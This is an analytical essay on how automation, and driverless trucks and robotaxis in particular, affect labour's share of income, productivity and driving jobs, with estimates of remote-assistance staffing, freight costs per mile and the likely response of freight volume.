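Workers' share of income can fall even when employment is stable. US Bureau of Labor Statistics data cover the nonfarm business sector, which makes up most of the private economy. Labour's share of output in that sector stayed mostly above 60% from the late 1940s until the early 2000s, then dropped to around 56% or 57% for much of the 2010s. In figures published in January 2026, it was 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

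Employment can hold up while the labour share falls because hours cancel out of the calculation:

labour share = (hourly pay × hours) ÷ (output per hour × hours) = hourly pay ÷ output per hour

Suppose an hour of work produces $100 of output and the worker earns $60. New machines raise output to $120 an hour, and pay rises to $66. Labour's share of output falls from 60% to 55%, although each worker earns 10% more an hour. These figures would be the same if employers also hired more people. Labour's share can also fall without any change inside firms if customers move to companies that employ few people for their size.

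Studies disagree about how much of the long decline in labour's share of income automation explains. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, attributed about half of the worldwide fall since the early 1980s to cheaper machinery and computers. In 2017, the International Monetary Fund attributed a similar proportion of the fall in advanced economies to technology. Both estimates include more than automation, since cheaper equipment can also help people with tasks they still do. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, calculated that about a third of the American fall came from the way statisticians estimate the income of the self-employed. They considered moving production abroad a leading explanation for the rest.

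All these estimates predate generative AI, so they cannot explain the latest fall. Quarterly figures also swing with profits. If AI had begun to shift income from workers to owners, one would expect a record low like the one in 2025, but the decline had begun two decades earlier.

### Productivity

If AI were reducing the labour needed per unit of output across the economy, output per hour should grow faster. American productivity grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and has grown by around 2% a year since, close to its average since 1947. Growth in a single quarter is too erratic to infer much about AI. In the third quarter of 2025, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier.

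The effect of even a useful tool could be hard to see in these figures. If AI saved 5% of the time on a quarter of all work, output per hour would rise by about 1.3%. Over three years, that is about 0.4 percentage points a year, which a recession, a change in the mix of industries or a later data revision could easily hide. Forecasts differ on whether the effect will become large. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an estimate by Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity over ten years.

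Productivity gains may also lag behind adoption. Firms first spend staff time on training, new procedures and checking the tool's work, which uses hours without producing anything to sell. Measured productivity can therefore stall or fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up strongly until the mid-1990s.

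Faster productivity growth reduces total hours worked only if output grows more slowly than output per hour. In the third quarter of 2025, output grew at an annual rate of 5.4%, slightly faster than output per hour, so total hours rose by 0.5%. Had output grown by only 3%, the same productivity gain would have cut hours by almost 2%.

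## Driverless vehicles: who still works when nobody drives

Driverless vehicles show more clearly than payroll records who still works alongside a machine. Supporters of the optimistic case are right that driverless trucks and taxis still depend on people, such as remote advisers, mechanics, cleaners and yard staff. The companies' own documents now allow a rough count of some of these workers.

### The rest of a truck driver's job

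Besides driving, a long-haul truck driver inspects the truck, checks the load, buys fuel, carries documents and deals with breakdowns, customers and police. On a driverless run, most of these tasks pass to people at the terminal or along the route.

| Task | Who does it when the cab is empty |
|---|---|
| Inspecting brakes, tyres and lights | Technicians at the terminal; sensors watch for faults on the road |
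| Coupling the trailer | Yard staff |
| Securing the load | Warehouse or loading staff, before departure |
| Fuelling | Terminal staff, or truck-stop staff in trials |
| Paperwork | Dispatchers and warehouse staff, mostly electronically |
| Breakdowns | Remote staff call a mechanic or a tow truck |
| Dealing with customers | Dispatchers and gate staff |
| Dealing with police | Remote staff, by phone |

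Few of these tasks disappear, although a driverless truck needs no log of working hours, because the legal limits apply to people. Inspection may even take more work. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents North American truck inspectors, has designed a stricter check for driverless trucks. A trained employee of the haulage firm examines the truck before it leaves, and the truck can then signal to officers on the road that it has passed.

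Driverless trucks are still being trialled at fuel stops and weigh stations. Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks, told investors in July that truck-stop staff fuel the trucks in its pilots, while the software drives them in and out of the fuel island. It had also begun testing its trucks at weigh stations under human supervision.

The remaining tasks take far less time than the driving. The trip from Dallas to Houston is about 240 miles, which takes four hours at 60 mph. If everything else takes an hour, removing the driver cuts human work from five hours a trip to one, plus any remote help. Freight on the route would have to grow fivefold to keep total human hours the same.

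Paid hours may fall by less than that. American haulage firms pay many long-haul drivers by the mile, so these drivers get little or no extra pay for inspecting the truck, refuelling and waiting. When a technician on an hourly wage takes over these tasks, the firm starts paying for that time. This is the opposite of what happened in banking, where mobile apps moved paid work to unpaid customers.

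Haulage firms that use Aurora's system expect to keep drivers for local work. In Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the president of McLane Restaurant says its drivers remain focused on "the critical last mile", the final leg of a delivery. The head of Hirschbach, another Aurora customer, says the system will take the longer and less desirable routes. But Aurora expects most of its 2026 revenue to come from runs between customers' own sites, which need no local driver at either end.

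### Driverless trucks in service

Aurora began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. A few weeks later it put a person back in the driver's seat. The truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for this because the vehicle contained prototype parts, according to *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans*, a *Financial Times* column carried by the *Irish Times*. Aurora said that the truck did not need an observer to run safely and that the observer would not operate it.

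By April 2026, the company reported 12 routes, seven customers for its driverless service and more than 370,000 driverless miles. Its trucks had covered over 5.3 million commercial miles in total, so a person had supervised about 93% of them. On some of the 12 routes, such as Dallas to Oklahoma City, the trucks still ran only under supervision.

Most "driverless" miles up to then probably still had an observer in the cab, so automation had barely reduced the human hours per mile. Aurora says the trucks it runs for the haulage firm Werner average more than 4,000 miles a week. At 55 mph, that takes about 73 hours, more than one full-time observer could cover.

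That began to change in summer 2026, when Aurora launched a second fleet with nobody behind the wheel. By the end of June, Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles since launch. The company expected to run 20 to 25 driverless trucks by the end of September and 200 by the end of the year. Aurora (2026) also said in its July results that Volvo planned to start driverless runs with the system in early 2027.

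Kodiak AI has run trucks with empty cabs for longer, but in an easier setting. It had delivered its first two driverless trucks to Atlas Energy Solutions by the start of 2025, according to Kodiak's *best of 2025*. Atlas owns and operates the trucks, which haul sand for drilling in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. Kodiak AI's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US financial regulator, lists 35 customer-owned driverless trucks at the end of June 2026. Together they had run for more than 40,000 paid hours without a driver, 71% more than at the end of March.

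Based on those totals, each truck averaged roughly 40 driverless hours a week between April and June, about the working week of one full-time driver. By this estimate, the fleet did as much driving as about 35 full-time drivers. The filing does not include how many staff load, repair and monitor the trucks, so the net change in human work is unknown.

Kodiak had not started driverless long-haul service by early September. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company had completed 93% of its safety case, the structured argument that the trucks are safe enough, and still planned to launch by the end of the year.

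Bot Auto, a private company in Houston, publishes no comparable filings. It completed a test run with nobody on board in 2025. Guthrie (2026) reports in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* that the company has committed to keeping its remote staff in the United States.

These fleets are too small to show what staffing will look like at scale. Aurora had $1 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, against $6 million in direct costs. Companies at this stage often employ people they hope not to need later.

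### How remote assistance works

Most driverless vehicles can ask a person for help. In the usual arrangement, the exchange has five steps:

1. The driving system meets something it cannot resolve, such as a blocked lane or a construction worker waving.
2. It sends a question and live camera images to a remote centre.
3. An available agent looks at the scene and answers, for example by confirming that a lane is closed or suggesting a way round.
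4. The system checks the answer against its own sensor data, then follows or rejects it.
5. If the connection fails or no answer arrives in time, the vehicle stops somewhere safe, typically at the side of the road.

The vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates throughout the trip. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo rejects a comparison between its agents and airline dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's agents respond only when a vehicle sends a request, and they do not continuously watch any vehicle.

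Whether remote staff drive the vehicles or only advise them largely determines how many people a fleet needs. A remote driver has to pay constant attention to one vehicle, so moving the driver from the cab to an office saves almost no working hours. An adviser can help one vehicle for a minute and then another, so a small team can serve a large fleet.

Advice also tolerates delay better than remote steering does. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to its agents abroad. A round trip to an agent abroad therefore takes about half a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 22 feet. That delay would be dangerous if the agent were steering, but it hardly matters when the car is stationary and the agent is only telling it whether a lane is closed.

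Some companies combine advice with remote driving. Tesla's staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph, and Baidu launched its robotaxis in China with remote operators who could take over. Kodiak has worked with Vay, a remote-driving company, on a way for people to steer its trucks through difficult spots at low speed.

Remote workers can determine what a driverless vehicle does even when they only give advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car's system could have rejected that information.

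### The staffing arithmetic

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time. Its 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. These figures give a rough measure of labour per mile:

70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week

4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 agent-hours = 340 miles per agent-hour

These figures don't include Waymo's average speed, but at an assumed 15 to 20 mph, including stops, human drivers would need 200,000 to 267,000 hours to cover the same distance. Remote assistance therefore takes 4% to 6% of the hours that driving would. With a 40-hour week and no allowance for leave, remote assistance would need about 290 agents, compared with 5,000 to 6,700 drivers.

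Driverless vehicles would have to cover 17 to 23 times as many miles before remote assistance employed as many people as driving the original miles would have. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of the agents work in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. The American agents' hours therefore equal 2% or 3% of the hours human drivers would have worked.

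Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carry no passenger. Human drivers also travel empty between fares, but if they did so less than Waymo's cars, they would need fewer hours to provide the same rides. Even if half of all Waymo's miles were empty and human drivers never drove an empty mile, remote assistance would take only 9% to 12% of the hours human drivers would need.

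#### Cleaners, mechanics and roadside crews

The 70 agents include a team in the United States that handles collisions, talks to police and arranges towing, but not the people who clean, charge and repair the cars or the crews who collect stranded ones. Some of this work consists of very small tasks. In early 2026 Waymo was testing payments of about $11 to DoorDash couriers in Atlanta for closing doors that passengers had left open, because a car cannot leave with a door ajar.

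Waymo's total for this work is not public, but an older figure suggests it could be large. In November 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had about 1.5 operations workers for each vehicle. At that rate, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles would need 4,500 workers. At 40 hours each, they would work 180,000 hours a week, or 68% to 90% of the hours people would need to drive the vehicles themselves.

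That is almost certainly too high for Waymo today. Cruise had only about 400 cars and was still developing its service, and a larger fleet can spread depots and staff over more cars. A taxi with a human driver also needs cleaning and repairs, which the driver often does or pays for, so only part of this work is new. But the 4% to 6% covers only one occupation and leaves out most of the people who keep the fleet running.

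### How often people step in

Nobody outside the companies knows how often driverless vehicles need help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, but none disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published in March.

The senator's report gives no reasons for the refusals. According to the report, the companies say their systems can perform every driving task safely without remote help, and that a vehicle would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office cites the school bus case as a reason to doubt that a vehicle would ignore such advice. The claim that the systems can drive safely without help would be easier to judge if the companies published the number of requests for remote help.

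Waymo's staffing figures limit how many requests its agents can answer. If every request took one minute and agents were never idle, they could answer about 700,000 a week, or one every 5.7 miles. At one minute per request, the true rate is lower, because agents must be idle some of the time to keep vehicles from queuing for help. The rate could exceed 700,000 a week if most requests need only a few seconds.

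In 2023, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said the company's cars received remote assistance for 2% to 4% of the time they drove. *The New York Times* reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The two figures are compatible if most interventions were short. A count of interventions alone can mislead because a two-second confirmation and a long rescue each count once.

Markey also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use agents abroad, and that those agents hold local driving licences rather than American ones. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a maximum. Axios reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is drafting legislation. Rules that kept the work in the United States would move some jobs there, but they would not change how many agents are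 needed per mile.

### Haul trucks in mines

Driverless trucks have been used in mines for longer than on public roads. Komatsu's system entered service at Codelco's Gabriela Mistral copper mine in Chile in 2008, and Rio Tinto began trials in Western Australia the same year. By 2024 the data company GlobalData counted about 2,000 driverless haul trucks in surface mines worldwide.

Driverless trucks are easier to run in mines than on public roads because they repeat a few private routes and the operator controls who else may enter. Even so, Rio Tinto still has controllers supervising its trucks from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from the mines. On site, crews recover stopped trucks, clear fallen rock and maintain the roads, and other workers operate the machines that load the ore.

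A truck that runs day and night needs several drivers to cover shifts, days off and leave. When the Canadian oil company Suncor announced a fleet of about 150 driverless trucks in 2018, it expected to eliminate roughly 500 jobs and create about 100, or 3.3 lost and 0.7 gained per truck. BHP's 2019 plan for its Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Australia would create a similar number of jobs per truck, with 56 new permanent roles for up to 86 trucks. BHP also promised that nobody there would lose a job. An employer can keep such a promise by moving drivers to other work.

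Both were company plans rather than measured results, and they leave out many existing jobs that continued afterwards. By Suncor's figures, though, there would be only one new role for every five old ones, so the mine would have to move five times as much material to employ as many people in haulage as before.

The gains in output have been much smaller than that. Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, with loading and haulage costs around 15% lower. Fortescue, another Australian iron ore producer, reported a productivity gain of about 30%.

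Mining employment in Western Australia reached record levels in the early 2020s, even as driverless trucks spread through its iron ore mines. Cheaper haulage probably explains little of this, because haulage is only part of the cost of ore, and the ore sells at a world price that depends heavily on Chinese steel production. New mines and growth in the mining of other minerals also created jobs.

### Where the law requires a person

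Some people remain because the machine cannot do their task, and others because a rule or contract requires them. Aurora's observer was in the second group, if the company is right that the truck never needed one. A change in the rule could end such a job, just as it could end the need for a radiologist's signature.

Even a small requirement can affect staffing. Under federal rules, the driver of a truck stopped on a highway must set out warning triangles or similar devices within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. If the firm had to send someone, a crew travelling at 60 mph could reach trucks up to ten miles away in either direction in that time, so the 240 miles between Dallas and Houston would need about 12 crews on call around the clock. A firm with a handful of trucks could not afford that, but one with thousands could.

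Aurora and Waymo applied in 2023 to use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead of warning triangles, which a person has to place on the road. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in December 2024, and Aurora challenged the decision in court. The agency issued a temporary waiver in October 2025 and granted an exemption in 2026. The exemption removed the need for a person to place the triangles, but a mechanic still has to come if the truck won't restart.

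California has been more cautious. Until April 2026 it banned tests of autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel. The trucks may use roads with speed limits of 25 mph or below only when those roads are on a direct route between destinations.

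The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued on 5 August to have California's new rules for autonomous trucks repealed. The union argues that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles failed to study and publish the economic impact of driverless trucks and did not properly weigh the risk to other road users. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, calls the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). State legislators passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in every heavy autonomous truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

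A permanent requirement of that kind would protect drivers' jobs, since each truck would still need a person. It would also remove most of the saving that could make freight cheaper, because the firm would pay for the person as well as the equipment. Shippers would then have little reason to send more freight.

China has tried a rule between these extremes. Guidelines its transport ministry issued in December 2023 allow fully driverless taxis in approved areas, but require at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. Road freight vehicles should in principle still carry a driver or safety operator. If the taxi ratio applied to all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles at all times, the company would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. They would work 168,000 hours a week, or 63% to 84% of the hours that human driving would take. If the ratio applied only to moving vehicles, they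 would work a third of the hours that human driving would take.

The technology seems to need far fewer people than a one-to-three rule would require. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles in 2025, and Waymo has about one per 43. Much of the human work under such a rule would therefore exist because the rule required it, though regulators may reasonably want spare staff in case a network failure or storm strands many cars at once.

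### A human driver at the head of a convoy

Another proposal is to keep a driver in the first truck of a convoy and have driverless trucks follow. The driver can interpret a police officer's signals, judge whether a flooded road is passable and walk back to help if a truck breaks down. The driverless trucks need less judgement because they can copy the first truck's path and speed. Having a person at the scene also avoids the wait for a crew, which matters most on remote roads with poor phone coverage.

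Even if convoys with a human driver in the lead truck work well, they keep only some of the drivers in work. In a convoy of four trucks with one driver, driving hours per truck fall by 75%, and freight would have to quadruple to keep the same number of drivers busy. The American start-up Locomation, which closed in 2023, planned a version with two trucks and a driver in each. One driver would lead while the other rested, and then they would swap, so the trucks could keep moving for most of the day. Each driver would have accounted for nearly twice as many miles a day.

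Convoys also have practical drawbacks. The trucks have to leave together for roughly the same place, and cars cut in between them. A separated following truck has to stop and wait unless it can drive safely on its own, in which case it may not need a leader for most of the trip. Convoys therefore suit military supply runs and isolated industrial roads better than busy interstates, where most freight firms would want to use them.

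## Forecasts of freight costs, freight volume and drivers' jobs

Most forecasts for trucking assume that highways are easier to automate than city streets. Driverless trucks could therefore run only between transfer hubs, which are yards beside highway exits. A local driver brings a loaded trailer to one hub, where staff attach it to a driverless truck. The truck takes it to another hub, and a second local driver takes it to its destination. Every load still needs two short trips by people, so cheaper long-distance freight could create local driving jobs while it removes long-haul ones.

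### Forecasts from before driverless service

In *Driverless?*, the sociologist Viscelli (2018) used interviews with engineers, haulage firms and drivers to compare six ways of using driverless trucks. He judged transfer hubs the most likely outcome without new policy. He then counted the drivers in the parts of the industry best suited to these hubs, where large firms run long highway routes and drivers do little besides drive. He found 294,000: 211,000 who haul full loads for one customer, 51,000 who haul combined loads and 32,000 who haul parcels between depots. Journalists at the time often wrote that the jobs of all 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers were at risk.

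Viscelli expected hubs to create more than 100,000 jobs, and thought new local and delivery jobs might eventually outnumber the lost ones. But part of that growth would come from online shopping, which doesn't depend on driverless trucks. The new jobs would probably also be worse. The long-haul drivers at risk earned about $47,000 to $69,000 a year, while drivers at ports, whose work most resembles hub work, earned $29,000 to $35,000 and often waited for hours without pay.

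The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco reached a similar count in *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020). They used survey data on how far trucks travel and what drivers do to estimate that automation might threaten 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs. They argued that higher figures included many local drivers and did not account for drivers' tasks other than driving.

In a 2022 study of long-haul trucking, Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav counted drivers' hours instead of jobs. Using a federal survey of shipments, they estimated that transfer hubs could affect 94% of long-haul hours if automated trucks could drive in all weather, but only 10% if the trucks stayed in the southern states where most companies were testing.

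The US Transportation Department published a much more optimistic forecast in 2021. Robert Waschik and colleagues put driverless long-haul trucks into a model of the whole economy, in which cheaper freight lowers the price of goods and raises spending elsewhere. In the model, the trucks raised total employment by an average of 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year over three decades. Drivers faced layoffs only if firms adopted the trucks quickly, because with slower adoption enough drivers would leave on their own. Such models usually let wages adjust until displaced workers find other jobs, so they are poor at detecting lasting unemployment.

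### The forecasts against 2026

Some older forecasts of job losses now look too high. The sociologist Karen Levy collected several in *RoboTruckers*, a draft chapter for a book on surveillance in trucking. Goldman Sachs expected trucking to lose about 300,000 jobs a year, and the International Transport Forum thought that demand for drivers in the United States and Europe could fall by 50% to 70% by 2030.

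The United States still had nearly 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers on payrolls in May 2025. Employment in trucking firms, which includes mechanics and office staff, fell from 1,493,100 to 1,467,200 during 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Job growth in truck transportation remains muted*. Driverless trucks can't explain that loss of about 26,000 jobs, since Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) put its driverless fleet at ten trucks that December. Freight demand was weak, and many haulage firms had parked some of their trucks. Employment in trucking firms had recovered slightly, to 1,471,300, by October 2026.

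*Driverless trucks move beyond trials* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Aurora now aims to have more than 30,000 trucks by 2030. Some of its trucks already run at a rate of over 225,000 miles a year. At that rate, 30,000 trucks would cover as many miles as about 78,000 average trucks do today. With one driver per average truck, that would equal a little over a quarter of Viscelli's 294,000 jobs. Analysts' average forecast in February was lower, at 12,248 trucks by 2030 (Visible Alpha, 2026). That many trucks would replace about 32,000 drivers. Even if Aurora has the 200 trucks it wants by the end of 2026, it would then have to multiply its fleet by 3.5 every year to reach its 2030 target.

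So far, the forecasts appear to have been more accurate about which jobs are exposed than about the local jobs that would replace them. Viscelli reported an industry expectation that trucks might take several decades to handle city streets routinely. By September 2026, Kodiak said its trucks were completing whole deliveries, including on surface streets, without human intervention, though an observer was still aboard. Aurora's focus on runs between customers' own sites also leaves less work for transfer hubs than Viscelli expected.

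In Kodiak's first planned highway service for a retailer, IKEA, a driverless truck would cover 219 miles of a 292-mile delivery route in Texas, and people would drive the rest. At 55 mph on the driverless stretch and 35 mph elsewhere, the whole route would take a driver about six hours. With the driverless truck, people would drive for about two hours.

### What a driverless mile saves

ATRI (2026), the trucking industry's research institute, estimates that running a truck in the United States cost $2.336 a mile in 2025. The driver accounted for $1.028 of this, or 44%, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports*.

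From 2027, Aurora plans to sell its driving system mainly as a subscription to firms that run their own trucks. Its target price is at least $0.85 a mile, reports CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). The calculation for an average firm is

$1.028 − $0.85 = $0.178 a mile

This lowers the total cost by 7.6%. The firm would save less if Aurora charged more than its minimum, or if the firm had to pay other staff to inspect and fuel the truck.

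Driver costs also vary widely around the average. In medium-sized fleets that haul full loads, driver wages were only 72.5 cents a mile, according to FreightWaves' *Trucking costs outpaced consumer inflation in ’25*. Average benefits bring that to about 93.5 cents, which reduces the saving from automation to 8.5 cents. Fleets of the same size with specialised equipment paid 95.3 cents in wages, so they could save more, but their loads are often harder to handle without a driver. Automation may therefore save the least per mile in the trucking jobs where it is easiest.

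#### Trucks that don't need to rest

Federal rules let a truck driver drive for up to 11 hours before they must take 10 hours off. Aurora's route between Fort Worth and Phoenix is over 1,000 miles, or about 17 hours at 60 mph. A single driver would need at least 27 hours with the required breaks. Two drivers taking turns can already avoid the long stop, but the firm has to pay both.

The more miles a truck covers in a year, the lower its purchase cost per mile. The truck itself cost $0.283 a mile in 2025, and the average truck covered 85,991 miles, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026). If a driverless truck ran twice as far each year and lasted as many years, this cost would fall by about 14 cents a mile. The actual saving would be smaller, because trucks wear out with distance and the firm would have to replace them sooner. Fuel and tyres would cost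 the same per mile as before, unless the software drove more economically.

Rest rules are also just one reason trucks stand idle. A driver who spent the legal limit of 60 hours a week at the wheel, at 55 mph for 50 weeks, would cover 165,000 miles a year. The average truck covers about half that. Much of the difference comes from time spent waiting to load, doing local work or parked for lack of freight. A driverless truck would still have to wait for warehouses that close at night, and might still lack a load for the return trip.

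Together, the two savings cut the cost by about 32 cents a mile, or 14%, to $2.02. Aurora's other prices suggest that this estimate is about right, since the company wants to charge more than $2 a mile when it provides the whole transport service, including the truck.

### How much more freight would move

Published estimates of how freight volume responds to price vary widely. Daniel Graham and Stephen Glaister's 2004 review of road traffic studies found an average elasticity of about 1 for freight. A 2010 review of European research by Gerard de Jong and colleagues also recommended an elasticity of about 1, which counts freight that switches to trucks from rail and water. The table shows how far volume would rise if haulage firms passed on the entire saving.

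| What changes | Cost per mile | Volume, elasticity 0.5 | Volume, elasticity 1 | Volume, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System replaces driver at $0.85 | $2.16 | +4% | +8% | +13% |
| Truck also runs twice as far a year | $2.02 | +8% | +16% | +25% |
| System also costs nothing | $1.17 | +42% | +100% | +183% |

These increases apply to trips that are driverless from end to end, so more freight would not create any work for drivers. On the IKEA route, people still do a third of the driving hours, so freight would have to triple to keep their total hours the same. But the saving applies to only three quarters of the miles, so at Aurora's price the whole trip gets about 10% cheaper. At an elasticity of 1, volume rises by 11% and people's total driving hours fall by 63%. Volume would triple only at an elasticity of about 10, far above the usual estimates. This calculation leaves out the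 cost of running the hubs, which would make the trip more expensive.

#### What would reverse the result

The price of the driving system makes the largest difference. If the system were free, the IKEA trip would be 38% cheaper, and an elasticity of 2.3 would be enough to triple freight volume. That elasticity is still high, but some kinds of freight might respond that strongly. A free system is unrealistic, but competition could bring the price well below 85 cents a mile. In 2025 Aurora was discussing 65 to 85 cents, according to *Aurora Innovation at Canaccord Genuity Conference*. At 65 cents, with the better use of trucks, the saving would be 22%.

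Speed could also attract freight that lower prices alone would not. A shipper who needs goods in Phoenix the next morning might switch from air freight to trucks, or move stock to a cheaper and more distant warehouse. Elasticities estimated from price changes don't capture this effect.

The result would also change if it included all jobs rather than only driving. More freight means more work in warehouses, repair shops and online retail, so the net effect on jobs across the economy could be positive, as it was in the Transportation Department's model, though this would not keep drivers in work.

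Other assumptions in the table favour the optimistic case. Haulage firms compete fiercely and would probably pass on most of their savings, but only a few companies sell driving systems, and they can keep the price of those systems high. Freight prices also change a lot for other reasons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation* page shows freight prices rising by 10% between July and October 2026, which is more than the saving from replacing the driver at $0.85.

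### Whether a driver shortage would absorb the losses

The industry often replies that it can't find enough drivers anyway. *The Future Is Autonomous, Not Jobless*, published in the trade paper Transport Topics, argues that good drivers will be in demand for decades because too few young people enter the profession and many drivers will soon retire. In 2021 the American Trucking Associations, which represents haulage firms, estimated a shortage of 80,000 drivers and warned that the shortage could double by 2030.

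The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* page forecasts 237,600 job openings a year between 2024 and 2034, while total employment grows by only 89,300 over the whole decade. About 96% of the openings therefore come from drivers who leave the occupation, although forecasts of openings are sometimes read as evidence of a shortage. *Skilled trades study projects 241,000 truck driver openings by 2030* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports another forecast, from a nonprofit that promotes skilled trades.

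If drivers were scarce, firms would have to raise pay. ATRI found that driver wages grew only moderately in 2025 and that firms had less need to compete for drivers. Trucking prices rose by 6% between July and September 2026, yet average hourly pay for the industry's non-supervisory workers rose only from $32.36 to $32.48. A 2019 article by Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco for the Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly found that the market for truck drivers worked about as well as those for other manual workers.

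High turnover explains much of the constant recruiting. Haulage firms that carry other companies' goods lose 44.2% of their drivers a year, compared with 17.1% at companies that carry their own, according to Wolfe's *Trucking By the Numbers* (2026). The gap suggests that many firms struggle to keep drivers because of the pay and conditions they offer. A real shortage could still develop. A freight analyst quoted in FreightWaves' *Up, then down* says that haulage capacity is tight and mentions stricter enforcement of the limits on foreign drivers' domestic trips as one of several pressures.

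The argument about retirements doesn't depend on a shortage of drivers. By the bureau's figures, about 10% of drivers leave the occupation each year. At that rate, about 30,000 of the drivers in Viscelli's 294,000 long-haul jobs would leave in the first year, and firms could leave their jobs unfilled. If Aurora added trucks evenly and reached 30,000 in four years, it would replace about 20,000 drivers a year, so few would need to lose their jobs. But new fleets rarely grow evenly. If Aurora's fleet multiplied by the same factor each year, more than two thirds of the trucks would arrive in the last year. They would replace about 56,000 drivers that year, well over the number who would leave.

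Drivers of combined loads and parcels would be most at risk of layoffs. Viscelli describes them as older, well paid and unlikely to quit, so their employers can't rely on turnover to shrink the workforce. Even without layoffs, there would be fewer driving jobs, and people who would have filled the vacancies would have to find other work.

### Drivers who stay in the cab

Levy expected automation in trucking to be "a slope, not a cliff", slowed by law, public fear and the many tasks besides driving. Her chapter supports this partly with the example of bank tellers, whose numbers have since fallen steeply. She describes three ways in which people might work with automated trucks:

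- **Handoff:** the truck drives in easy conditions and the person in the cab takes over in difficult ones.
- **Network coordination:** people and machines handle different parts of the journey, as at transfer hubs.
- **Hybridisation:** the driver keeps driving, while cameras and wearable sensors track the driver's body and attention.

Some in the industry imagined that handoffs would free drivers to process orders, learn a second trade or nap. Levy doubts this, because drivers would have to take over in the situations that leave the least time to react. Drivers who rarely drive also lose skill, and people are bad at watching for rare events. In psychologist Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiment, people watched a clock hand for occasional irregular jumps, and after half an hour they were 10% to 15% less likely to notice one. Later studies found that drivers in automated vehicles showed signs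 of tiredness and distraction after only ten minutes.

An employer who needs a bored driver to stay alert has a reason to install a camera that watches the driver's eyes. Handoffs can therefore lead to hybridisation, and drivers can keep their jobs but lose much of the independence that attracted them to trucking. Their pay could also fall, because a firm that has bought an automated truck may not want to pay the full mileage rate for miles the truck drives itself.
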